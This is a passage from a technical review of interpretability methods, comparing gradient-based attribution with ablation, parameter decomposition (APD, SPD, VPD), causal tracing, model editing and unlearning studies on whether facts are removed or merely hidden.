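A single ablation can be misleading, as another of the networks shows. After Khemais deleted one direction from an attention head, the network treated 93% of plain inputs as if they were coded, but still got 96% of coded inputs right. From that result alone, one would conclude that the model needs the head for plain inputs. But when Khemais extended the ablation to the MLP block in the same layer, accuracy on plain inputs recovered to over 99%, and the network took 98% of coded inputs at face value.

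The MLP block takes the head's output as input, so their contributions don't simply add up. Across 39 ablations of five networks, the additive theory predicted the answers less accurately when the components interacted more (rank correlation −0.83).

### Where gradients predict zeroing well

Kramár and colleagues rank components by gradient score, then test the highest-ranked ones by intervening on them directly. This catches components whose scores are too high. A component whose score is too low may never be tested this way, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how likely it is that they missed an important one.

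Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared the first-order estimate with zeroing. Their components were sparse autoencoder features, each a small piece of the residual stream. They zeroed one feature at a time, at every token except the first, and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer to questions on topics such as countries, arithmetic and repeated patterns. They also calculated the first-order estimate for each prompt by multiplying the gradient by the change that zeroing would make to the feature.

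| Model | Predicted direction was right | Correlation with real effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 0.97 |

The percentages leave out cases where zeroing had no effect. The gradient nearly always predicted whether zeroing a feature would make the answer more or less likely. In the Gemma models, it predicted the size of the change less reliably.

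Guo and colleagues compared the gradient with a probe, which predicts the effect from how the feature's activation and the answer's log-probability vary together across prompts. The probe got the direction of the effect right in only 17% to 35% of cases. Much of that failure occurs because the probe reads only the last token of a prompt. If a feature is inactive there, the probe predicts no change, which Guo and colleagues count as a wrong direction. The gradient's own accuracy is therefore more informative than its lead over this probe.

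Guo and colleagues give the example prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They picked it after their main analysis, so it's only an illustration. Zeroing the feature ranked first by a method based on observed activations raised the probability to just 0.353. Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this disturbed the stream only a quarter as much. The gradient predicted both effects closely. It was less accurate when they zeroed ten features together, predicting a rise in log-probability of 0.479 (in the paper's standardised units) when the actual rise was 0.381.

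Averaging activations and gradients across prompts before multiplying them can also distort the estimate. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 1 on one prompt, and an activation of 0 and a gradient of −1 on another. The first-order estimate is that zeroing the feature lowers the output by 4 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, an average of 2. If we average first, the activation is 2 and the gradient is 0, so we predict no effect. When Guo and colleagues used an average gradient instead of each prompt's own, the typical error doubled in GPT-2 and nearly quadrupled in Llama, but rose only slightly in the Gemma models.

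They also measured how far the linear approximation holds by adding increasing amounts of a feature's direction to the stream. At the largest activation the feature reached on any test prompt, the prediction was wrong by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the selected features, depending on the model. At five times that amount, it was wrong by that much for 65% to 74% of them.

Ye expected the gap between gradients and ablation to be wider in larger and more complicated models. Guo and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, because the gradient did well even though their smallest model is more than a hundred times larger than Ye's. But the two studies also differ in other ways. Guo and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the planned change, used each prompt's own gradient, and removed a tiny part of the network at a time. Removing a whole attention head or MLP block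 is a bigger change, and the gradient may predict its effect less accurately.

### Scoring components by zeroing many at once

All these comparisons treat the effect of removing one component, or swapping its output, as the truth that a gradient score should match. If components back each other up, that isn't the whole truth. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, instead ask for scores that predict what happens when several components go at once. Their method, COAR, works as follows:

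1. Choose an input, such as one photo.
2. Zero a random 5% of the network's components and record the margin for the right answer.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times with different random groups.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the margin from which components were left in place. Each component's coefficient is its score.

They tried this on ResNet-50, an image network with 22,720 filters, using 100,000 random groups. Adding up the scores to predict the effect of new groups gave an average correlation of 0.65 with the real margins. Adding up the effects of zeroing each filter alone gave only 0.34, and the first-order estimate, which approximates single zeroing, did worse.

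Zeroing components one at a time poorly predicted the effect of removing 5% of the network together. A gradient score that disagrees with single zeroing may therefore still be right about a component's role in a group, although here the gradient predicted the effect of group removal even less well.

COAR only partly solves the problem of backups. In the example with heads A and B, removing A matters only if B is missing too. If each random group contains 5% of the components, B is missing about one time in twenty, so A's score would be about 0.1, a twentieth of its contribution to the margin. Larger groups would reveal more such pairs, but they damage the network more. Shah and colleagues found that zeroing 15% of the filters in their ResNets significantly reduced accuracy. An adversarial search for the most damaging group would find backed-up components more often than random sampling would.

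COAR also works with a gentler intervention. On a smaller image network, ResNet-18, Shah and colleagues halved the activations of each random group instead of zeroing them. The network's outputs stayed much closer to normal, yet the scores were very similar to those from zeroing. The scores from halving also predicted the effects of zeroing new groups. This makes it less likely that the scores from zeroing were an artefact of abnormal activations. However, the test covered only one small network, and halving would be a poor guide to zeroing for components whose effect on the output changes sharply near zero but little elsewhere.

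The scores can also identify a group of filters that matter for one concept. Shah and colleagues took ten photos of chain-link fences and 50 other photos, and looked for the filters whose scores differed most between the two sets. Zeroing eight of the 22,720 filters in ResNet-50 cut accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, while overall accuracy stayed the same. The network needed at least some of those eight filters to recognise the fences, but this doesn't show that they store the concept.

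*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to find good groups of components instead of sampling them at random. The method gives every component an adjustable score. Each training step picks a random group size, keeps roughly that many of the highest-scoring components, and replaces the others with their values on a different input. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores so the kept components preserve the model's original answer. After one step, the expected scores match a form of integrated gradients. Later steps can account for combinations of components, because each new gradient comes from a network in which other components are already partly replaced.

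This method leads a public benchmark for finding circuits in language models, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark measures how strongly the kept components favour the right answer over a wrong one, compared with the intact model, and averages this over circuits of different sizes. A method whose circuits matched the intact model at every size would score about 1. The chosen components therefore favour the right answer far more strongly than the whole model does, probably because the method leaves out components that reduce that preference. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit, and add a second measure based on how often the right answer wins. Their method also does best on that measure, which is better evidence that it finds the components the answer depends on.

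## How parameter decomposition moved from gradients to partial ablation

The scores and ablations so far apply to components that someone chose beforehand, such as heads, filters or sparse autoencoder features. A network's real computations may not follow those boundaries. Parameter decomposition also searches for the components, by splitting the network's weights into simpler pieces. This requires measuring whether each piece matters on a given input. The first version used gradients, and later versions remove pieces partly or wholly and check how the output changes.

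### Weights as a sum of pieces

The small layer's weights, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, are a sum of two pieces:

(2, 1) = (2, 0) + (0, 1)

For the input (1, 0), we can subtract the second piece from the weights and the output is still 2. For (0, 1), we can subtract the first. Each piece here is one neuron's weight, but a piece can also spread over many neurons and layers. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue with a single mechanism. They argue that one direction across all the weights implements this fact, even if the neurons are scattered. Removing that direction should change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

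The same weights can be split in endless ways. For example, (2, 1) also equals (7, −3) + (−5, 4), but that split is useless as an explanation. Braun and colleagues therefore look for simple pieces that add up to the original weights, and they want the network to need as few of them as possible on any input. A piece is simple if it reads few patterns from a layer's input and writes few patterns to its output.

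The decomposition is made without target data. Someone interested in Paris would then run it on prompts about Paris and Marseille and look for pieces that matter only for Paris. Such pieces would be evidence of what the model needs for the fact, but they wouldn't show that the fact is stored nowhere else.

### Gradient scores in the first method

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, repeats these steps:

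1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs and compute the slopes of its outputs with respect to its weights.
2. Use the slopes to score every piece on every input.
3. Keep the highest-scoring pieces, up to a number fixed in advance, and run the network on those alone.
4. Adjust the pieces so that this reduced network behaves more like the original, while the pieces still add up to the original weights and stay simple.

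The score of piece P on input x is

A(x) = √(average over outputs of (gradient of the output · P)²)

Removing the piece subtracts P from the weights, so the dot product with its sign flipped is the first-order estimate of how zeroing the piece changes that output. Squaring stops a rise in one output from cancelling a fall in another.

Braun and colleagues used this score only as an estimate. They defined the unused pieces as those an experimenter can remove wholly or partly, in any combination, without changing the output. They couldn't check this directly, because with 100 pieces there are about 10³⁰ combinations of full removals alone.

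They explain why it isn't enough for the pieces to add up to the original weights and for one piece to suffice for each task. Pieces 1 to 99 could be unrelated networks, each good at one of the original network's tasks, and piece 100 could be the original weights minus the sum of the other 99. These pieces would meet both conditions but reveal nothing about how the original network works. The trick works only if the other 99 pieces are all removed at once, because removing only some of them leaves a meaningless mixture of weights.

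Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks in which they knew what the pieces should be. Two of these networks stored 5 features in 2 dimensions and 40 features in 10 by letting the features overlap. APD found pieces that pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were only 0.893 and 0.935 times the correct length. Another network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, and APD found a piece for each function.

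They then removed half of the pieces at random from this last network. The output barely changed if they spared the pieces needed to process the input, and changed a lot if they didn't. The pieces didn't separate the network's functions cleanly, because some also helped compute a second function.

APD often needed extensive tuning to find the right answer. Braun and colleagues name the gradient scores as one possible cause. Their example is saturated attention, which can't explain the fragility they saw because their toy networks had no attention heads. But those networks did have switched-off neurons, which also have a slope of zero. The researchers also suspected interference between the overlapping features. One remedy they suggested was to learn, for each input, how much of each piece to keep.

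### Removable by any amount

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) took up that suggestion. Its method, SPD, gives each piece a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. If g is 0, removing any amount of the piece, alone or together with other unimportant pieces, should not change the output. If g is 1, the network needs the whole piece. If g is 0.95, up to 5% of it can be removed.

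During training, SPD multiplies each piece by a mask m, the share of the piece that remains:

m = g + (1 − g)r

SPD draws the number r at random between 0 and 1, separately for each piece. With g = 0.6 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.8. SPD then runs the network with the masked pieces and penalises any difference from the original output. It also penalises high values of g, because otherwise it could get a perfect score by marking every piece as important.

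Suppose the network has a single weight of 2, the input is 1, and the output is their product. Someone splits the weight into A = 2, B = 5 and C = −5. We keep A whole and remove different amounts of the others:

| Share of B kept | Share of C kept | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| ½ | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | ½ | 4.5 |

An experimenter who only removed B and C together would call both unimportant, because their effects cancel. Under SPD, if g is 0 for both, the random masks produce an average squared error of about 4.2. Setting g to 1 for both eliminates the error but adds the importance penalty. The solution with the lowest total loss shrinks B and C to zero and keeps A, which is the sensible description of this weight.

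Gradient scores wouldn't miss B and C either, since the slope is 1 and both would score 5. Gradient scores fail when the function is flat. Suppose a neuron multiplies an input of 1 by a weight of −1 and replaces negative results with zero. We split the weight into two pieces, +2 and −3. The neuron is off and its slope is zero, so both pieces get a gradient score of 0. Removing both pieces also leaves the output at 0. But if we remove half of the −3 piece, the weight becomes 0.5 and the neuron switches on, which shows that the −3 piece was keeping it off.

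Removing only part of a piece can also reveal a dependence that zeroing misses. In the earlier self-repair example, head B takes over when head A is gone, so zeroing A leaves the margin at 1. Suppose B takes over only once A's output has fallen by half. Removing a quarter of A then lowers the margin to 0.5, so A can't be removed by an arbitrary amount without changing the result, while B can, as long as A stays. If B instead immediately made up for every small loss, either head could count as unimportant, but not both. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that, under their definition, a piece can be causally important even though the network would produce the same output without it.

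Measuring the importance value g for every piece on every input would take too many runs, so SPD trains a tiny network for each piece to predict g from how strongly the input activates that piece. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the right value may depend on what happens in later layers, which these networks don't take as input.

SPD also uses simpler pieces than APD: each lies within a single weight matrix, responds to one input pattern and produces one output pattern. On the two toy networks with overlapping features, the pieces were 0.993 and 1.010 times the correct length, so they were no longer shrunken. SPD also succeeded on a version with an extra middle layer, where APD had failed, and on a three-layer version of the function-computing network, where APD had struggled. Results on the deeper networks still varied with the random starting point.

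APD and SPD gave different results for the output weight matrix of the network that computed 100 functions. APD split the matrix into about 100 pieces, roughly one for each function. SPD found 50 pieces, nearly all of them important on every input, which suggests that the matrix works as a single unit. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right, but they attribute APD's mistake to a poor choice of how many pieces to keep, not to its gradient scores.

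### Masks chosen to do the most harm

Random masks rarely find an unusual combination of pieces that must be weakened together to break the output. If the output breaks only when ten particular pieces are all below a tenth of their full strength, a random draw will reveal this about once in ten billion tries. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore added masks chosen to damage the output as much as possible. The method is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

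VPD starts with a set of masks and uses gradient ascent to move the output further from the original. Each mask must stay between g and 1, so the mask of a piece with an importance of 1 can't change. VPD then adjusts the pieces and their importance values to reduce the difference in output. In the single-weight example, the worst masks remove all of B and none of C, or the reverse, which gives a squared error of 25, about six times the average under random masks.

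The researchers applied VPD to a language model with 67 million weights in four layers, which they had trained on a large public collection of text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were in use at the end of training. On average, 205 of the pieces in use, or about 2%, had an importance above zero at each token.

To test how well the pieces reproduced the model, the researchers measured the loss of the model rebuilt from them on new text and found how far into training the original model had first reached the same loss.

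| Version of the model | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, unmasked | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

Removing the pieces with zero importance raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after less than an eighth of its training. If those pieces were irrelevant, the loss would not change. The 205 pieces therefore account for much of the model's behaviour at a token, but not all of it.

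The decomposition did much worse against masks optimized to be harmful. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the masked model's predictions with the original model's using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent on the masks, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. The search had to use the same values of r for all 128 test texts, so it couldn't tailor them to each one. The researchers describe the decomposition as somewhat robust to about 20 steps and "clearly not at all robust" to 160 or more.

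They add that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable. One reason may be that a network with overlapping features has many tiny leftover effects. Suppose 10,000 pieces are irrelevant to an input, but half of them each raise a logit by 0.001 and the other half each lower it by 0.001. Random masks typically change the logit by about 0.03. But a search that removes only the pieces that raise the logit lowers it by 5, enough to change most answers, even though no single piece matters. A failure under a long search can therefore mean either that VPD has mislabelled an important piece or that the search has combined thousands of negligible effects. We can't tell which from the divergence alone.

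Another test better supports removing pieces in every combination. If unimportant pieces only had to be removable all together, a method could split one computation into many narrow pieces and switch on a different one for each kind of input. Partial masks prevent this by leaving several of the narrow pieces on at once, which makes the output too large. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with between half and four times the usual number of pieces available, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They compared this with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a layer using a long list of features. The number of features in use rose almost in proportion to the number available.

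VPD also reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did for a given number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the methods on matching objectives, but VPD then did better than the transcoders when tested on an objective it had not been trained on.

Some of the pieces cross boundaries that earlier experiments assumed, such as those between attention heads. In one attention layer, one head attended mostly to the previous token, so someone testing heads would probably have credited that head with the behaviour. But VPD found a piece of the query weights that spans several heads. Removing it greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query pieces had very little effect.

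### Gradients as scores and as a search tool

The definition of an unused piece stayed nearly the same across the three methods. Braun and colleagues had already required that unused pieces be removable in any combination, and the later methods test this more directly. SPD and VPD still use gradients to train the pieces and the importance values, and VPD also uses them to find harmful masks. But both methods now score whether a piece matters by the network's actual output after a change, and use gradients only to choose which changes to make.

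This reduces the effect of gradient errors but doesn't eliminate it. If the slope is flat or points the wrong way, the search may stop at a fairly mild mask and miss a more harmful one, so the harm it finds is only a lower bound on the worst possible harm. The same decomposition looks much more robust when tested with 20 steps than with 160.

The improvement from APD to SPD is weaker evidence against gradient scores than it might seem. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq and colleagues offer four explanations for it:

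- SPD doesn't need to know in advance how many pieces to keep.
- Every piece can learn from every input, whereas APD adjusted only the highest-scoring ones.
- SPD has no separate penalty for complicated pieces, which had shrunk them in APD.
- SPD learns importance from actual removals instead of estimating it from gradients.

They present these as hypotheses, and their experiments changed all four at once. The third probably explains the corrected lengths without involving gradients. Besides changing the masks, VPD added a penalty on pieces that are important too often and used a different kind of network to predict importance, so we can't credit the move from toy networks to a language model to harmful masks alone.

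A cleaner comparison would replace only SPD's learned importance values with gradient scores or integrated gradients. Another useful test would compare each piece's gradient score in a finished decomposition with the effect of removing that piece. Gradients might predict the effect of removing a single piece quite well, since Guo and colleagues found that they nearly always predicted the direction of the effect of zeroing one sparse autoencoder feature. They would probably be less accurate when thousands of pieces are removed together, as these definitions require.

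## Why a successful gradient edit can mislead about location

Gradient ascent on VPD's masks can break a model's output by combining many changes that hardly matter separately. Training a component's weights with gradient steps is similarly good at finding changes that alter a concept, which makes its success hard to interpret. Suppose an experimenter trains only one attention head until the model stops saying that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The head may not have carried the fact, because training keeps any change to the head that lowers the loss, including one that builds something new there. This happened with the idle neuron that five gradient steps trained to suppress "Paris".

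We can infer from a successful gradient edit that a component carries a fact only if the same training would have failed at a component that didn't carry it. Researchers can check this by training other components in the same way, and in several experiments training them also worked.

### Causal tracing and layer edits

The dispute started with Hase and colleagues, who compared where facts seemed to be in GPT-J with how well edits worked there. They located facts by causal tracing, a method from the developers of ROME:

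1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of the right answer, "Seattle". In this case it was 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Run the noised prompt again, but at one token restore the original outputs of the MLP blocks in a few neighbouring layers.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

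tracing effect = (restored − noised) / (original − noised)

If restoring some layers brings the probability of "Seattle" back to 0.462, their tracing effect is 0.5.

Early to middle layers had the largest effects on average, so ROME's developers made layer 6 the default place to edit GPT-J. But individual facts varied a lot, and many of the 652 that Hase and colleagues traced seemed to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

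At layer 6, ROME did slightly worse on the facts that tracing places there, with a correlation of −0.13 between tracing effect and edit success. This correlation should be positive if edits work best where a fact is stored. At most other layers, it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

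That tiny gain overstates the case against tracing. ROME succeeds almost completely at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there is very little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. Their other editing tasks are a better test. In one, they lowered the probability of the right answer, and one of their methods was gradient training of a single layer, with a cap on how far each weight could move. Across the tasks and methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing never explained more than another 3.2%. The original ROME result also held when they located facts by zeroing representations instead of restoring them.

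They suggest this happens because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit at one layer could then override what the others add to the residual stream. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong, since it may correctly identify which activations carry a fact while the model runs, even if an experimenter can change the fact through other weights. But tracing might also misplace facts, since nobody knows where GPT-J stores them. In either case, a successful edit at layer 6 isn't evidence that the fact was stored there.

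### Truthfulness in sixteen heads

Wang and Veitch gathered what looked like very strong evidence for one location, then tried the same edits at random locations. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. For each head they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output whether the model has just read a true or a false answer. The 16 heads with the most accurate probes were the candidate location.

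They first tried a simple intervention, adding to each chosen head's output the difference between its averages on true and false answers. They scored the model's new answers for truthfulness and informativeness and multiplied the two scores, so that a model couldn't do well by saying nothing definite. They then repeated this with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The located heads scored much higher (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

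The comparison includes a random control, but the probes and the intervention both depend on the same activations. If a head's output hardly differs between true and false answers, its probe will be poor and the direction added at that head will be mostly noise. The comparison may therefore have tested the quality of the directions more than the importance of the heads.

Wang and Veitch next replaced the simple intervention with an optimised edit. They trained it on 6,560 pairs of true and false answers to make the true answer more likely than the false one. In each layer, the edit adds this to the residual stream:

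(a · o) × Wb

Here o is the joined output of all the heads in the layer, W is the output projection, and a and b are learned in training. The number a · o controls how strongly the edit acts on each token. The vector b determines what the edit adds, and it is zero except at the chosen heads.

At the 16 located heads, the optimised edit worked about as well as training every head in the model the same way. At 16 random heads it often worked just as well, even though those heads had looked useless under the simple intervention. Wang and Veitch then trained 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five matched the result from training every head, and none of the five had an accurate probe. At that rate, about 200 heads in the model could each match that result alone, but a sample of 24 makes this estimate very uncertain.

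Wang and Veitch describe a method in which only b is restricted to the chosen head, while a can read the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. An edit at a random head might therefore use information about truthfulness from other heads, which makes it even harder to infer from the edit's success that the chosen head carried the concept.

Location still mattered somewhat. Nineteen of the 24 single heads fell short of the best result, so some heads gave more control than others. The located heads also had a slight advantage when the model had to rank fixed answers instead of writing its own. Wang and Veitch caution that this isn't rigorous evidence of a location.

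The experiment's implications for a single small gradient step are less clear. With four pairs per update and two passes through the data, each edit took about 3,300 updates. A single small step has far less opportunity to build a new mechanism, and Wang and Veitch didn't compare the effects of such steps at different heads. Small steps might still distinguish the located heads from random ones. But a small step can have some effect even at a component the model isn't using, as with the idle neuron, so even a clear difference would be evidence about where the concept can be changed.

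### Hiding an answer or removing a fact

An edit counts as successful in these experiments if the model's answers change. But a model can stop giving an answer even though its weights still contain the fact.

Suppose a model has learned ten unrelated facts. For each, a stored weight of 4 supports the right answer, and all ten pass through a shared gate that multiplies them by 1 on the way to the output. One kind of unlearning sets the stored weights to 0 and removes the facts. Another sets the gate to 0 and hides them. The model now gives none of the answers in either case. We then retrain it on five of the ten facts until their support is back to 4:

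| | Support for the five retrained facts | Support for the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Facts removed | 4 | 0 |
| Facts hidden | 4 | 4 |

If the facts are hidden, retraining opens the gate and brings back the other five too, but if the facts are gone, it restores only the ones it teaches.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used this idea as a test. They split the unlearned facts into two halves, retrained the model on one half and measured its accuracy on the other. They found that a little retraining brought back knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, recovered facts that model editing was meant to delete. They did this without retraining, by rewording the prompt or reading the answer from the residual stream.

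The facts used for retraining have to be independent of the facts used for testing. If all the unlearned facts are about basketball players, a model retrained on half of them can learn to answer "basketball" for everyone on the list. It would then score perfectly on the other half even if unlearning had removed everything it knew about those players.

### Looking a fact up and reading it out

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) use such tests to argue that location does matter. (This is a different group from Guo, Li and Chen, who compared gradients with zeroing.) They accept that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, but claim that a different way of locating facts leads to edits that are harder to get around.

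Guo and colleagues worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and with facts about which sport each of 1,567 athletes plays. Earlier research had suggested that early MLP blocks look up the sport and add it to the residual stream at the athlete's name, and that later components extract it and turn it into an answer. To find the lookup layers, the team trained probes to read the sport after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8, depending on the model. Causal tracing and attribution patching, which score components by their effect on the final answer, tended to give higher scores to the later, extracting components.

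The researchers then trained different parts of the models to stop associating basketball players with basketball while preserving other facts and general text prediction. They measured how often the models still gave the right sport, first with the original wording and then with a multiple-choice question listing four sports.

| Part trained | Original wording | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% |
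| Whole model | 0% | 19.6% |
| All MLP blocks | 0% | 27.9% |
| Attribution patching's choice | 0% | 76.7% |
| Causal tracing's choice | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |

Training the components selected by attribution patching suppressed the answer completely in the original wording, but the models still picked it from a list about three times in four. Testing only the original wording would have shown no difference between this edit and the one to the lookup layers.

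However, most of the lookup layers' advantage is over badly chosen locations. Training the whole model did nearly as well, and both results are below the 25% expected from guessing. The random components failed even on the original wording, which seems to contradict Wang and Veitch. But Guo and colleagues tuned the training settings for causal tracing's components and reused them for the random components, so these may just have needed larger steps.

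Editing the lookup layers worked better in another task, in which the researchers reassigned 16 or 64 random athletes to the wrong sport. In multiple-choice questions, models with edited lookup layers chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes. This restored up to 63% of the other athletes' true sports after edits to components identified by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

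The relearning result is weaker evidence for the lookup layers than those two figures suggest. According to the paper's appendix, training the whole model, all the MLP blocks, random components or random MLP blocks was also "competitive" on this test. So causal tracing was clearly a bad way to choose where to edit, but the lookup layers weren't clearly better than a random choice. On facts from CounterFact, retraining recovered at most 7% wherever the edit had been made, so the test couldn't distinguish between the locations.

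Guo and colleagues also probed the edited models. After edits to the components that causal tracing had identified, probes could still recover the original sport from early layers almost perfectly, which suggests that these edits hid the answer. After edits to the lookup layers, the probes recovered it much less often. But the researchers had chosen those layers with the same kind of probe, so an edit there was likely to do well by this measure.

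Another of their experiments suggests why gradient training so often hides facts. To replace a set of facts from CounterFact, they used gradients to choose about six million weights and set them to zero, instead of changing weights gradually. When the search covered the whole model, it zeroed 1.3% of the weights in the extracting heads and only 0.10% of those in the lookup layers. Extracting heads probably serve many facts at once, which would make disabling them an efficient way to suppress an answer. A loss on the final answer does not favor removing the fact itself over suppressing the answer.

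### Unlearning in the right region and the wrong one

If editing a located region works no better than editing a random one, the method used to locate it may be at fault. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ruled this out by choosing where in the model to put the knowledge.

The researchers first tested three published methods for locating knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, using TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Each method picked 10% of the neurons in the MLP blocks, and the researchers trained only those neurons' outgoing weights to unlearn a tenth of the questions. They scored the trade-off between forgetting and retention over the whole run, with higher scores better. Random neurons scored 0.529 in Llama, compared with 0.491 to 0.525 for the three methods. The gap was wider in OLMo2, where random neurons scored 0.582 and the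 three methods scored 0.508 to 0.542.

For the main experiment, Lee and colleagues trained each model on the facts it should keep, then taught it the target facts by changing only a random 10% of the neurons (the true region). They then unlearned the target facts in either the true region or another 10% that didn't overlap with it (the wrong region). Four unlearning methods, two models and two scores gave 16 comparisons. The true region did better in nine and the wrong region in seven, and none of the differences was statistically significant (all p-values were above 0.3).

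The wrong region did about as well as the true one even when Lee and colleagues trained each region to make every MLP block's output match that of a model that had never learned the target facts. They ran this test because the four unlearning methods may have been too crude to benefit from the right location. Three of them work from the model's final output, and the fourth randomises the model's internal activations on the target data, so none guides the region back to what it computed before the model learned the facts.

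This is stronger evidence than the comparison with causal tracing, because the researchers knew which weights had changed when the model learned the facts. But both regions were random samples from the whole network, so each contained about a tenth of the neurons in a typical layer. A neuron in the wrong region could cancel what a neuron in the true region added to the stream in the same layer. Guo and colleagues compared whole layers, where such substitution is harder, so the choice of layer could matter even if the choice of neurons within it doesn't. Lee and colleagues scored forgetting and retention, but the two regions might have differed under relearning.

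### Forgetting a class of pictures

SalUn's selection of weights by gradient size has a similar problem. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, tested whether that selection has any effect. They used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes such as cats and frogs.

To make the network forget cats, for example, they trained it on cat photos with random wrong labels and on other photos with the right labels. They changed the half of the weights with the largest gradients, a random half, or all of them. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 0% each time. To look for remaining traces of the class, they averaged the network's internal features over five photos of it and counted how many other photos of the class they could identify by closeness to this average.

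| Network | Photos identified |
|---|---|
| Unlearned through the largest gradients | 93.2% |
| Unlearned through a random half | 93.9% |
| Unlearned through all weights | 93.6% |
| Retrained from scratch without the class | 41.5% |
| Untrained | 25.5% |

The network no longer labeled cats as cats but still grouped them together, and the choice of weights made no meaningful difference. Habbati and colleagues confirmed with a statistical test that the three unlearned versions were within five percentage points of one another.

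They also measured the gradient before any unlearning, so these results are directly relevant to a single small step. About 92% of the gradient's squared length was in the later layers, compared with about 95% for photos of the classes they wanted to keep. The selected weights were also hardly specific to a class, since the selections for two different classes overlapped about as much as one class's selection overlapped with the selection for the retained photos. A large gradient in a late layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer carries the concept of cats, because the gradient would probably be large for trucks too. An experimenter can guard against this by computing the gradient for several unrelated concepts and looking for components that stand out for only one.

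A follow-up by Habbati and colleagues partly refutes their first explanation for the equal results, which was that every selection allows changes to the same late layers. They froze the last block and the classifier, which held more than 80% of the gradient's squared length, and trained only the earlier layers, about a quarter of the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%. The network could therefore learn to stop naming the class through changes to its earlier layers, even though the gradient was concentrated in the late ones.

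Location did affect one measure of what remained. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 narrower classes, the five-photo method identified 59.0% of the forgotten photos after training only the early layers, compared with 25.5% after SalUn. With a linear probe, the figures were almost the same, at 92.2% and 92.5%. All of these results come from one small image network, and larger models may distribute their gradients differently.

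### Relearning without a memory

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that a network can start rebuilding a feature immediately after an exact ablation. The quick return of knowledge after unlearning therefore doesn't show that the knowledge was there all along.

Their simplest model has two layers. An encoder turns the input into internal numbers, and a head reads those numbers to make a prediction. Between the two, a fixed operation P removes every direction that encodes an unwanted feature u. The network then continues to train, with P in place, on data in which u still helps to predict the answer. If w is the head's weights, gradient descent changes the encoder's weights on u in proportion to

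−Pw × average of (error × u)

Neither factor requires any trace of u to survive inside the network. Pw is the direction the head reads after the ablation, and the errors correlate with u because the network can no longer use it.

For example, let the right answer be c + u, where c and u are independent and each have mean 0 and variance 1. After the ablation, the network outputs c + ku with k = 0, so its output does not depend on u. If the loss is half the squared error, its expected slope with respect to k is k − 1, which is −1 at the start. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, one step of ordinary training raises k to 0.1. Ten steps raise it to 0.65, so the network relearns most of its use of u even though none of that use remained after the ablation.

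The feature also returns in a new place. The encoder's weights along the removed direction get no gradient and don't change, while the new encoding grows along a direction the head already uses for other purposes. In a network with a residual stream, every block before the ablation gets gradients that favor rebuilding the feature. An experimenter who finds the feature in some component after retraining can't conclude that it was there before.

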